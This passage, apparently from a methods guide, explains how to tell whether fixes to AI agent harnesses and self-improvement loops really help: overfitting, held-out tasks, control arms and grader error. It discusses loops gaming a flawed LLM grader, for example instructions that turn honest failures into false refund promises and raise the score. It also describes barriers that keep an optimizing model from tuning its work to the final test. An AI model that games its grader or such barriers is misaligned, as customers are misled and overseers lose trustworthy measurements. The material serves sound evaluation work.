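In one experiment the methods had no access to the unit tests, the scripts that decide whether a solution works. In the other, they could use the test results both to learn from and to pick the attempt to submit. The scores below are percentages, averaged over the three models and two runs:

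| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, unchanged harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, each model had to judge its own work, and harness evolution ended up scoring slightly lower than the unchanged harness. GPT-5.4 fell the most, from 75.3 to 69.7. Some of that fall could be chance, since the unchanged GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4 in this experiment and 56.9 in the other with the same set-up.

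When tests are available, parallel sampling has the same number in both columns because the tests pick out a successful attempt whenever there is one. Its 82.0 therefore describes five tries by the old agent, and comparing it with a single try by the new agent would be unfair to harness evolution. Pass@5 is a better comparison because it gives both methods five tries. The old harness solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once, and successive rewrites solved 79.0%. Someone watching the loop would have seen failed tasks turn into passes round after round, but rerunning the original harness would have produced slightly more of these passes. On pass@1, the evolved harness scored 2.1 points above the original, on the same tasks that had guided its evolution.

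Wang, Zhu and colleagues then split the benchmark into 45 tasks for rewriting the harness during harness evolution, 10 for choosing the best version, and 34 unseen tasks for the final test. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 63.3 to 64.5, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 54.4 to 53.0. The average stayed at 63.2. Doubling the budget for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help.

They interpret this as a strong tendency to overfit. The scores alone are weak evidence for that, because there was so little gain to lose. The gain on the same tasks with tests available was about 2 points, which a test on 34 tasks could not distinguish from zero. It is safer to conclude that the loop found no large improvement that works in general.

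The rewritten harnesses are better evidence of fit, at least for harness scaling. For a task about counting the tokens in a dataset, the new prompt contained the dataset's configuration and column names. For building a compiler, it specified which version of another program to install. For recovering a database, it included an instruction to verify all 11 records. Harness evolution added more general advice to its shared harness, such as copying fragile files before changing them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest another possible reason why that advice didn't raise scores. Current models can solve most of the solvable tasks in this benchmark with a shell and a basic prompt, and many of the remaining failures may be impossible to fix with any harness.

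### Learning from failures alone

The shop's team read only failed traces, which show what went wrong but not what would have worked. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested an extreme version of this approach. For each model, they assembled a stream of tasks that it had failed in all three preliminary runs. The agent started with no stored experience, and as it worked through the stream, a program updated it using only the runs that failed again. Neither the agent nor the program received scores, correct answers or explanations from the grader.

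The study covered ten models and three frameworks. ReasoningBank stores lessons as notes, SkillOpt edits a skill document, and Evo-Harness updates guidance in the harness. The four environments were household chores in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), customer service (a corrected τ²-bench), online shopping (WebShop) and tasks on realistic websites (WebArena-Verified). After each update, the agent retried once each of the failed tasks that had led to the update. At intervals, the researchers also froze the agent and tested it on separate tasks that it never learned from.

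The agents repaired some of their source tasks (3.5% to 15.4% on the websites) but rarely got better at unseen ones. On a discussion forum, for example, the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recovered 11.1% of its source tasks while its success rate on unseen tasks fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. That fall is only two tasks out of 27, so the evidence for a general pattern is how often similar results occurred. Most configurations on the websites finished at or below their starting score. Exceptions included Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, whose score on unseen shopping tasks rose from 21.6 to 32.2. A longer stream of 800 household tasks did not bring sustained improvement either.

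Even the repairs may be partly luck. Requiring repeated failures removes nearly all the easy tasks, since a task with a 90% chance of passing fails four times in a row only once in 10,000. But a task with a 10% chance of passing fails four times in a row 66% of the time, and it can then pass on the next try even if the agent has learned nothing useful.

Zhao and colleagues had people compare samples of the lessons with the traces. Depending on the set-up, between 25% and 53% of the updates gave the wrong cause. In one household task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. The stored lesson described this as a success and recommended searching every container of one type before moving on to the next.

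In five configurations, the researchers checked the lessons by hand and kept only the correct ones. Retries of the source tasks improved modestly in all five, but in four the final score on unseen tasks was no higher than with no lessons. The correct lessons were still about specific steps in the source tasks.

Qwen3.5-27B improved more on unseen tasks when it learned from successful runs than when it learned from failures, even with the grader's feedback or extra turns to investigate what had gone wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the successful runs came from different, easier tasks. Still, the shop's team could easily try reading some traces where the agent handled a refund correctly before writing a rule about refunds.

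Most development teams have more to work with than these agents did, including a grader and people who know the business, so their fixes may well transfer better to new tasks. Automatic loops sometimes produce fixes that transfer too. In *EMHO* (2026), a study of simulated robots, evolved harnesses also beat the original on held-out tasks, although in several runs the later rounds raised scores only on the tasks used for the search. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, chose a harness by its validation score and measured a gain of 25 points on the test cases of a legal benchmark. That harness looks up relevant labelled examples for each case, a method that can work on unseen cases. However, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites five earlier studies in which gains shrank or disappeared on new tasks.

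### How to read a typical before-and-after report

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of a gain measured on the development tasks. Claude Opus 5 had to improve DSH, an existing harness from DeepSeek, for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Instruct, whose weights stayed fixed. From the logs of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude found that the agent sometimes stopped when an output was cut off, accepted its own claims to have finished a task without checking them, and shut down background services that a task needed. Claude then changed the control code to prevent all three.

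| Three attempts at each of 89 tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.3% | 40.8% |
| Tasks solved in all three attempts | 15 | 26 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 41 | 48 |

Results were mixed on 26 tasks before the change and 22 after, which under Miller's formula implies a standard error of about 2.6 points from luck alone. The average gain over many repeats on these tasks is therefore probably between 5 and 16 points. Meng and colleagues ran all 89 tasks before and after, so regression to the mean among the failed tasks doesn't explain the increase. The changed harness is almost certainly better on this benchmark with this model.

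Much of the improvement is in reliability. Eleven more tasks succeeded every time, while seven more succeeded at least once. Kim and colleagues found a stronger effect of the same kind on their legal benchmark, where 21 of the 25 points gained came from tasks the old harness had already solved at least once in 64 attempts. Such gains are valuable to a shop, but they don't mean the agent can now do many things it never could before.

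The case study doesn't show how much the new harness would help on other command-line work. Claude Opus 5 could test its ideas on the same 89 tasks and read public material about the benchmark, and Meng and colleagues state that the scores are not held-out. Nobody measured whether the three changes help elsewhere, though they sound general, and continuing after a cut-off output ought to help almost anywhere. The size of the gain could depend on how often these faults occur in Terminal-Bench. With only one research run, it's also unclear how often Claude Opus 5 would find something equally good.

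*RSIGym* reports another case in which a gain disappeared on a larger set of tasks. The model Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve itself by further training, and compared several versions on six tasks. The best version scored 75.0% on them, against 58.2% for the original model. On all 37 tasks, that version scored 56.3% and the original scored 56.7%.

### When the same tasks are the right test

To check whether a fix has removed a fault, a team has to recreate the situation in which the fault occurs. Kim and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. One question depended on the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old harness used its second search to restate the question, and in 128 runs it never retrieved the article about the producer, George Litto. The new harness searched for the name found by the first search. It retrieved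 the article in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and the traces show why the answer changed.

A team rarely needs 128 runs. If the old agent fails a task ten times out of ten, its true pass rate is below about 26% with 95% confidence. If the new agent then passes ten times out of ten, that is strong evidence of a repair. One failure followed by one pass is very weak evidence, because in the shop's example this happens on 30 tasks without any fix. The team can also count the fault directly, which for the refund instruction would mean checking how often the agent issues a refund without looking at the return window, whatever the final grade.

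Luan and colleagues developed a more controlled test. It replays the recorded run up to a chosen step and then lets the agent continue live, so the correction acts on the same history that led to the fault. When they intervened at a step with visible symptoms of a fault and gave guidance based on those symptoms, one attempt repaired 20.1% of the 536 failures. Intervening at a random step without that guidance repaired 3.7%. These interventions repaired individual runs, and a lasting change to the agent would still need testing on other tasks.

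Rerunning old tasks is also the natural way to catch regressions, which are failures at things that used to work. Plausible fixes cause them surprisingly often. *Harness-R1* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemini 3.5 Flash read full evidence of an agent's failures on household tasks and wrote patches for the agent's harness. The agent's successes fell from 208 out of 500 tasks to 177. In the worst batch, they fell from seven out of ten to none. That batch's patch made the agent put down the first object too early in tasks that required collecting two, and overrode decisions that the agent had previously got right.

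Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, compared agents with and without added skills in nearly 6,000 runs on office tasks, and found many tasks that the agents solved only without the skills. Sometimes a skill's description in the prompt changed what the agent did, even when the agent never used the skill. They recommend reporting gains and regressions separately, since an average can hide both.

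Regression to the mean affects these tests in the opposite direction. In the shop's example, about 30 of the 120 tasks that passed will fail when rerun, and a team that treats each failure as damage will reject good fixes. One remedy is to limit the regression tests to tasks that the old agent passes nearly every time.

A suite of old tasks is much less useful for finding new faults. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes an automatic loop that accepted about two dozen changes after replaying situations that the model proposing the changes had already seen. Some of the recorded runs were identical for more than a dozen rounds in a row, and the loop kept reporting the same failures. The paper concludes that repetition makes "a useful regression sentinel", but that finding new faults requires deliberately adding new cases.

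Fitting a harness closely to its test tasks is an advantage when the agent will face the same tasks again. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found large gains from harness scaling on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public games whose rules the player has to discover. The aim is to do well at each game, and nobody expects a harness built for one game to work on another. With a limit of 2,000 actions per game, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, skills and tools as it played. It did better on 19 games and worse on four. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, it wrote a tool for comparing symbols that it had been misreading, and finished all six levels in 256 actions. When it could rewrite only its memory, it had completed one level in 1,415 actions. On five longer games and simulations from the EdgeBench benchmark, the gains over a fixed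 harness were smaller, at 13% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4.

The fact ledger from OpenAI's example would be useful in the same way to analysts who keep asking about that one company. Hundreds of the shop's customers ask where their parcel is each week, in nearly the same words, so a fix tailored to that question is worth having, but one tailored to a single customer's half-delivered gift card order will probably never be useful again.

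## Choosing among many fixes: held-out tasks and control arms

Teams usually try more than one fix. The shop's developers might draft ten instructions that could correct the refund fault, run each on the 200 tasks and keep the one that scores best. Automatic loops can try hundreds. Each score depends partly on how good the fix is and partly on luck, so the highest-scoring fix has usually been luckier than average, even if nobody wrote it with particular tasks in mind.

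### The luck of the winner

Suppose all ten fixes have a true gain of zero, and each measured gain has a standard error of 2.8 points, as in the shop's paired comparison. If the ten errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest measured gain will average 4.3 points, or 1.54 standard errors. There is also a 22% chance that at least one fix will look significantly better than the old agent, judged by its 95% interval. The average largest gain grows slowly with the number of fixes, from 1.6 points for two to 7.0 for a hundred.

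The example somewhat overstates the problem because it assumes that the errors in the ten measured gains are independent. The team would normally compare all ten fixes with the same run of the old agent, and an unusually low score in that run raises all ten gains equally, without changing their ranking. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found that errors specific to each candidate made up 44% to 60% of the variance in their experiments. At 50%, the best of the ten useless fixes would appear to gain about 3.0 points.

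Real fixes differ in merit as well as luck. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the true gains, *e* the standard error of each measurement, and κ the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws (1.54 for ten). With independent errors, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain on average by

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

If the true gains of the shop's ten fixes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring fix will have a measured gain of about 5.3 points and a true gain of about 1.8. Picking that fix is still the right decision, because 1.8 is better than the average fix, but it would be a mistake to report 5.3 as its gain.

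Hu and Tang measured this in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries by topic, or solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model saw four failures and wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. They also tested the resulting instructions on 600 items that the loop never used. When the loop chose versions using 16 items, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the 600. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the bank queries, scores in the 16-item loops rose by an average of 12.5 points, while accuracy on the 600 items fell by 0.6 points.

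They found the same problem in GEPA, a program that evolves prompts, when it had 16 items for choosing among them:

| Starting prompt | Task | Gain on the 16 items | Gain on 600 other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Question types | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Basic | Bank queries | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Basic | Mathematics | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA's best earlier prompt | Question types | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA's best earlier prompt | Bank queries | 25.0 | 4.1 |

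GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this doesn't undermine them. A team with a well-tuned agent should worry about the last two rows, where scores rose by 25 points even though there was little left to gain. None of these tasks involved an agent working in steps. Hu and Tang expect agents' extra randomness to increase the overstatement, if the fixes vary in merit by the same amount.

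### Three sets of tasks

The remedy is to measure the winner again on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in finding, writing or choosing the fix. Teams that try many fixes usually divide their tasks into three parts:

- On the search tasks, they read traces and write fixes.
- On the selection tasks, they compare the candidate fixes and choose one.
- On the final test tasks, they run the old agent and the chosen fix, and report the difference.

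The winner's luck on the selection tasks shouldn't carry over to the final test. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic loop of this kind, which diagnoses failures in small batches of search tasks and patches the harness. If a patch improves the score on its batch, the loop also scores the patched harness on the selection tasks. When the budget runs out, the harness with the best selection score gets a single final test, and the loop makes no further changes. The paper reports gains of 9 to 10 points on three agent benchmarks, so gains can remain even with a careful split.

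Splitting the tasks makes the final estimate less precise. If the shop keeps 60 of its 200 tasks for the final test, the 95% interval around the gain widens from ±5.4 to ±9.9 points. Running five trials per task would narrow it to ±6.1. Writing new tasks for the final test is better if the team has the resources. Related tasks also need to stay on the same side of the split. If five tasks describe the same situation with different customer names, someone who writes a fix after reading one of them has in effect seen all five.

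Even a small final test removes most of the exaggeration in the estimated gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions from their 16-item loops on 64 unused items, which added 10% to the cost. The estimate was then right on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a gain of 3 points.

A small selection set harms the accuracy of the reported number more than it harms the search. With GEPA, the real gain didn't grow when the selection set grew from 16 items to 256, partly because comparing candidates on fewer items left room for about ten times as much search. In the Qwen loops, larger sets brought larger real gains on question types, but not on mathematics.

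### How a held-out set wears out

A team can use held-out tasks for only one final test. If the result is disappointing and the team tests another fix on the same tasks, the earlier result has influenced what the team tries, so the tasks are no longer held out. This happens even if nobody reads a trace, because the scores alone give the team information about which changes suit these particular tasks.

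Suppose 20 wording changes make no difference in general, but each happens to raise or lower the score on the held-out tasks, typically by a point. A team that tests all 20 and adopts only the best one gets a false gain of about 1.9 points. If the team instead tests them in turn and keeps every change that raises the score, the false gain is about 8 points, assuming the effects add up.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) includes a stress test in which a self-improvement loop used the same 20 HotpotQA questions both to propose changes to an agent's memory and choice of evidence and to decide which changes to keep. The average gain on those questions reached 24 points, but the gain on 100 separate questions did not grow as much.

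*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard corrections for multiple tests don't solve this. They allow for the number of fixes and rounds, but they assume that nobody designed the fixes using earlier results on the same tasks.

### Rationing what the held-out set reveals

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to use a held-out set many times. The team never sees the set directly. It sends each question, such as the success rate of a new agent, to a program called Thresholdout, which works as follows:

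1. The program starts with a threshold, for example 4 points, and a budget, for example five.
2. It computes the agent's score on the search tasks and on the held-out tasks.
3. It compares the two scores. If they differ by less than the threshold, to which it has added a little random noise, it returns the search score. The team learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
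5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If one fix scores 74% on the shop's search tasks and 73% on the held-out tasks, the program will probably return 74%. If another scores 80% and 68%, the program might return 69% and deduct from the budget, which shrinks only when a fix has fitted the search tasks too closely. Because of the noise, no single held-out task has much influence on any result, so the team can't gradually learn the peculiarities of the set.

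Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. But the guarantee is of little use to the shop. For 20 questions, a budget of five and 95% confidence that every answer is within 5 points of the truth, their formula requires more than 20 million tasks. A small team can still follow the principle of revealing as little as possible, but without the guarantee.

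*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler method, designed for public machine-learning competitions. The method publishes a new score only if the entry beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so competitors can't learn from small fluctuations. In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of entries, while the Ladder's error grows more slowly than the logarithm of that number.

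Sun and colleagues go further and tell the loop only which candidate, if any, was accepted. Their method, REUSE, counts every sequence of decisions that could have led to the current round and requires stronger evidence as that number grows. With four candidates per round and an overall error rate of 5%, the shop would need a true gain of roughly 10 points to pass reliably in the first round. By the tenth round, after two acceptances, it would need 17 points, which is impossible when only 16% of the tasks change result. With 10,000 tasks, it would need 2.4 points in that round.

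They tested REUSE on a loop in which a model proposed changes to a program that predicts forest types. A simple rule that used 2,000 examples and accepted the best-scoring candidate in each round made 75 false acceptances in 30 runs, nearly a fifth of the total, while REUSE made none. But the final programs were about equally good. Their true improvement was 7.04 points with the simple rule and 7.02 with REUSE, and the simple rule overstated its improvement by only 0.43 points. Hu and Tang also found that stricter acceptance rules did not produce better final results than keeping whatever scored highest. Stricter rules seem most useful to a team that needs to know which of its changes worked.

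### Evidence that reuse can be harmless

For years, image recognition researchers chose models by their scores on the same public test sets, with no noise added to the scores and no limit on how often they could check them. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new images for one of these benchmarks, closely following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. Newer models lost less than older ones, the opposite of what we would expect if researchers had been overfitting to the old images.

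*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* extended the retest to a larger benchmark. The models kept almost the same ranking, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new images. The improvements were therefore real, although the old scores were too high. Blum and Hardt likewise found little overfitting in entries to an actual competition.

This result may not apply to agents. The image test sets contain 10,000 and 50,000 images, and researchers learned mostly from total scores. Agent batches often have fewer than 200 tasks, and the developer or model that writes the next fix may read the full trace of every failure. In the experiments above, overstatement was large with 16 or 20 items and under half a point with 2,000.

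Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, provide some direct evidence for agents. They ran four earlier methods of harness evolution and their own on 120 legal tasks, then tested the resulting harnesses on 40 unused tasks from the same benchmark and on three other benchmarks of office work. These are the gains in points over the original harness:

| Method | 120 tasks used in the search | 40 unused tasks | Three other benchmarks, average |
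|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| HarnessX | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | 1.7 | 1.6 | −1.7 |
| AHE | 1.3 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

Like the image models, the four earlier methods kept most of their gains on tasks of the same kind, although 40 tasks are too few to measure a 2-point gain well. On different benchmarks, their gains mostly disappeared. The harnesses seem to have adapted to the benchmark as a whole more than to its individual tasks, and testing on held-out tasks from the same batch can't reveal that.

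Reusing tasks is therefore probably a modest problem for a team that has thousands of them and looks only at total scores, but it can be severe for a team that has a few dozen and reads every trace.

### What would have improved the score anyway?

A held-out gain can be real but have a different cause than the team thinks. Suppose the shop's team gives a language model 80 failed traces, lets it write and test 30 sets of notes, and finds that the best set raises the held-out score by 6 points. This gain alone doesn't show that the agent learned from its mistakes. Trying 30 sets of notes might have found a good one without any traces, and the notes might help only because they make the agent write longer answers.

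A control arm is a comparison condition that gets everything except the ingredient under test. The shop could run several:

| Possible cause of the gain | Control arm |
|---|---|
| Any added text | The old agent with a neutral note of similar length |
| Any search | The best notes from the same model and number of tries, without the failed traces |
| Any extra computing | The old agent with the same additional attempts, tokens or reasoning effort |

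Mitra and Saluja built the first two into an experiment published in November 2026. Their agent was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model whose weights stayed fixed, and a larger teacher model wrote notes for it. For the main comparison, they generated customer-service conversations that stop at a single decision, such as whether to change an address or ask a question first. The teacher read the agent's failures, proposed lessons, checked them on a separate set of cases and kept those that helped. In the control arm, the same teacher followed the same process under the same budget limits, but was given a fixed sentence instead of the agent's failures. The test had 2,997 sealed decisions.

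| Agent's notes | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None (standard harness) | 70.3% |
| From a search that never saw the failures | 76.8% |
| From the agent's failures | 80.9% |

Of the 10.5-point gain between the first and last rows, the search alone produced 6.5 points, or about 60%, and access to the failures added 4.0, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 5.7. Comparing only those two rows would credit the whole gain to the failures. Their effect is real, but smaller than the 5 points that Mitra and Saluja had said in advance they would consider worthwhile. The search's entire gain came from one of the three types of decision, where the instructions to both teachers already contained the rule that the agent needed, so the search had in effect found a good way to restate that rule.

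The lessons from failures did not demonstrably help in full conversations. On the retail part of τ²-bench, with 114 tasks and four trials of each, the standard harness succeeded in 82.9% of conversations and the agent with lessons in 81.6%. The interval around the difference runs from −5.9 to +3.3 points, so a small benefit or harm is still possible. The lessons did change the behaviour they targeted, as the number of conversations in which the agent changed an order's items before its address fell from six to zero. But fixing all six, out of 456 conversations, could add little more than one point to the success rate.

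### A lesson that passed the screen and a note that said nothing

In a separate experiment, Mitra and Saluja screened individual lessons on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use. This part has 200 scenarios, each in two versions. They used 50 scenarios for writing lessons, 30 for screening them and 120 for the final test, keeping both versions of each scenario in the same group.

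The screen was much stricter than keeping the highest score. It switched each lesson on and off at random over 2,820 runs, and a lesson passed only if it showed a credible gain of more than one point and no serious harm in any group of tasks. None of the eight lessons from failures passed. One lesson from the search without failures did, which was to call the command that displays the current directory when the directory is unknown. Its estimated gain was 4.9 points in the screen but −0.31 on the 120 held-out scenarios, with an interval from −3.65 to +3.12. The true gain is therefore very unlikely to be as large as 4.9 points, and may be zero.

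The agent scored higher with the neutral note than with either set of lessons. The note contained no advice. It stated only that functions were available, that requests would arrive one at a time, and that the agent should handle each one and reply. With this note, the agent scored 4.5 points higher than with no note. The interval, from 0.7 to 8.4, isn't adjusted for the number of comparisons in the study, so Mitra and Saluja treat the result as exploratory. It is still a good reason to include a neutral note in such experiments, because a team that tested a real lesson against no note at all, and measured a gain of 4.5 points, would naturally credit the advice.

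They also audited the benchmark's grader, after Epoch AI found score-changing defects in 8 of 15 sampled items. Two model-based reviewers examined the test material without seeing the agents' results, and their lists of defects were final before anyone compared the scores. They judged 146 of the 240 held-out items clearly defective, almost always because the grader would mark a correct response wrong. On the remaining 94 items, both sets of lessons scored about 6 points below the standard harness, though neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. The advantage of the neutral note shrank to 3.4 points, and its interval includes zero.

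Mitra and Saluja list several limits. They studied one small model, with its reasoning mode off, on two benchmarks. Both teachers knew the target rules, so the main experiment tests whether a teacher can phrase a known rule so that the agent follows it, not whether failures help a teacher discover one. The agent made only single decisions, so it had no chance to explore or recover from a mistake. On BFCL, the teacher that worked without failures had documentation that the other teacher lacked, so the two arms differed in more than one way. The two searches had the same budget limits but may still have proceeded differently. The proportions might well be different for a larger agent and a teacher that doesn't know the rules, but any team can copy the design.

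### Paying for the same gain with computing

Extra computing is often the simplest alternative explanation for an improvement, and the easiest for a team to overlook. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared harness evolution with plain retries, allowing both the same number of attempts. Kim and colleagues instead gave the original harness a stronger model or more reasoning. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated applications, they optimized two harnesses for GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort. Both scored lower than the original harness did at high effort, on single attempts and over 128 attempts. Raising the reasoning effort would have improved scores more than either optimization, though at a higher cost per run.

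The comparison was more favourable to the new harness on the legal benchmark, where the 20-billion-parameter version of the model in the new harness beat the 120-billion version in the original harness by 16 points on a single attempt. With 64 attempts per task, the larger model solved 60% of the tasks at least once and the smaller model solved 56%. The new harness would be the better choice for a product that gets one attempt per customer.

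The edits may show where the extra computing went. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 improved an agent that answers questions about office documents. Several edits made the agent research each question more than once in parallel and merge the answers, and the last few raised the number of parallel attempts from three to six. This is a legitimate improvement if the owner is willing to pay for it. To find out what the other edits contributed, the owner would need to give the original harness six parallel attempts and the same merging method.

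### Two ways to guard the final test

HarnessOpt-Bench measures how well language models improve other agents' harnesses. Its scores would be unreliable if the models could tune their work to the final test, so Ursekar and colleagues limit what the optimizing model can see. It gets the inputs, results and full traces for the search tasks, but only the total score for the selection tasks. The final test tasks are absent from its working environment, and a separate server runs them after the model submits its harness. For each of the search and selection sets, the model can request up to 100 evaluations, which together can add up to no more than four full passes through that set. These are technical barriers, so they don't depend on the model following instructions.

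RRSI, the method of Xia and colleagues, uses the same tasks for search and selection and aims to make the search loop less prone to overfitting. Before the search, they run the unchanged harness repeatedly to measure how much its score varies by chance. The loop then rejects any candidate that scores below the best so far by more than this amount, and accepts extra cost only if the gain is large enough to justify it. Another model reads each proposed edit and rejects those that contain task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. Later rounds allow fewer changes at once, which makes it easier to see what each one did.

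The final tests also differ. Ursekar and colleagues run the submitted harness three times on each unseen task from the same benchmark, but they measured the original harness once in advance and reuse that score. Xia and colleagues rerun the original harness in the same period as the new one, and they add benchmarks that the search did not use.

Each approach has produced evidence about selection luck. In HarnessOpt-Bench, 115 of the 162 runs with a selection score did worse on the final test than their best selection score. If the selection and final test tasks were equally hard and luck played no part in the choice, about 81 should have done worse. Ursekar and colleagues caution that the final test tasks may have been harder. When Xia and colleagues switched off their safeguards, the score on the search tasks rose from 90.5 to 92.8, but the average on the three other benchmarks fell from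 43.6 to 40.3, barely above the original harness's 39.7. Part of RRSI's advantage over the original harness may come from extra computing, since it used 2.42 million tokens per trial against 1.56 million, and no control arm gave the original harness the same allowance.

If a team's agent already works well, the remaining gains may be smaller than the boost luck gives to the top score among ten fixes. On the command-line tasks in HarnessOpt-Bench, optimization removed 31% of the failures of a starting harness that did nothing, 13% of those of a simple working harness, and 2% of those of an established coding agent, which raised that agent's success rate by about one percentage point. A colleague who hasn't seen the fixes could write a separate set of test tasks and withhold them until the team has chosen a fix, but confirming a gain that small would take thousands of tasks.

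## When one grader both finds the fault and judges the repair

Held-out tasks and control arms don't help against a grader that makes the same mistakes on every set of tasks. Suppose the shop's grader is a language model that reads each conversation and decides whether the agent solved the customer's problem. It can't see the shop's database, so it sometimes passes a conversation in which the agent promised a refund and never issued it. In most improvement loops one grader does two jobs: it picks out the failures that developers read, and later it scores the fix. The case against this arrangement has four steps:

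1. The grader errs systematically, so it tends to misjudge the same kinds of run.
2. Its verdicts determine which runs the team treats as faults.
3. The fix is therefore aimed partly at the grader's errors.
4. The same errors then affect the score of the fixed agent.

If all four conditions hold, the reported gain can exceed the true gain on the same tasks. How often they hold and how much they inflate the reported gain depend on the loop.

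### What errors do to a measured gain

Let *p* be the agent's true success rate, *s* the share of successful runs that the grader passes, and *f* the false-pass rate, which is the share of failed runs that it passes. The score is then

$$m = ps + (1-p)f$$

With *p* at 60%, *s* at 95% and *f* at 10%, the score is 57% + 4% = 61%. Both *s* and *f* matter, since a grader that passes everything has a perfect *s* but an *f* of 100%. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well models write graders, therefore scores the graders on both *s* and 1 − *f*.

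If *s* and *f* are the same before and after the fix, the measured gain is (*s* − *f*) times the true gain. For the shop that factor is 0.85, so a true gain of 10 points is measured as 8.5. A grader with constant error rates understates improvement and harm in the same proportion, even if it makes many errors.

Overstatement requires *s* or *f* to change. Writing 0 for the old agent and 1 for the new one,

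$$m_1 - m_0 = (s_0 - f_0)(p_1 - p_0) + p_1(s_1 - s_0) + (1 - p_1)(f_1 - f_0)$$

Suppose the team adds an instruction to reassure customers. True success stays at 60% and *s* at 95%, but *f* rises from 10% to 30%. The score goes from 61% to 69%, although the agent solves no more problems than before.

This can happen with exactly the same grader, because *f* is an average over different kinds of failure. Say the grader passes 5% of failures in which the agent admits that it couldn't help, and 55% of those in which it promises a refund that never comes:

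| 200 runs of each agent | Before | Passed | After | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 120 | 114 | 120 | 114 |
| Failures the agent admits | 72 | 3.6 | 40 | 2 |
| Failures with a false promise | 8 | 4.4 | 40 | 22 |
| Total | 200 | 122 | 200 | 138 |

The instruction has turned 32 honest failures into false promises, which is worse for customers and raises the score by 8 points.

### Which failures the developers get to read

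In the "before" runs, the grader fails 78 conversations. Of these, 72 are real failures and six are successes that it misjudged, so about 8% of the traces the developers read are misleading. A fix written from these traces will mostly target real faults. Changing the agent until the six misjudged conversations also pass would add 3 points to the score without helping customers.

The grader's errors make up a larger share of the apparent faults as the agent improves. At a true success rate of 95%, the same grader would wrongly fail about ten runs out of 200 and correctly fail nine, so about half of the apparent faults would be the grader's errors. Defective test items have a similar effect, and most items were defective in Mitra and Saluja's audit of a tool-use benchmark.

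Nobody reads the eight false passes, so nobody writes a fix for them or deliberately exploits them. But if the team tries many fixes and keeps the one with the highest score, a fix that produces more false promises has an advantage. The third step of the argument is therefore stronger for a loop that chooses among many candidates than for a developer who reads some failures and writes one instruction.

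*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop that would be especially vulnerable to this problem. A language model compares each output with the previous one, and its preferences guide the next edit to the harness. If that model favored longer answers, every round could make the answers longer and be scored as an improvement.

A loop can also find faults without verdicts. *VISE* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) revises an agent's skills by having a model compare the written instructions with the source code of the tools they describe. For a task of counting objects in a video, the instructions told the agent to inspect the scripts but didn't explain which inputs to supply or that the count would appear in the printed output. The revision added both explanations.

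Liu and colleagues applied this method to skills from four existing revision methods, and compared it with giving those methods various kinds of feedback from the benchmarks' graders. GPT-5.5 did both the revising and the tasks. These are the average success rates over three runs of each task, as scored by the benchmarks' own graders:

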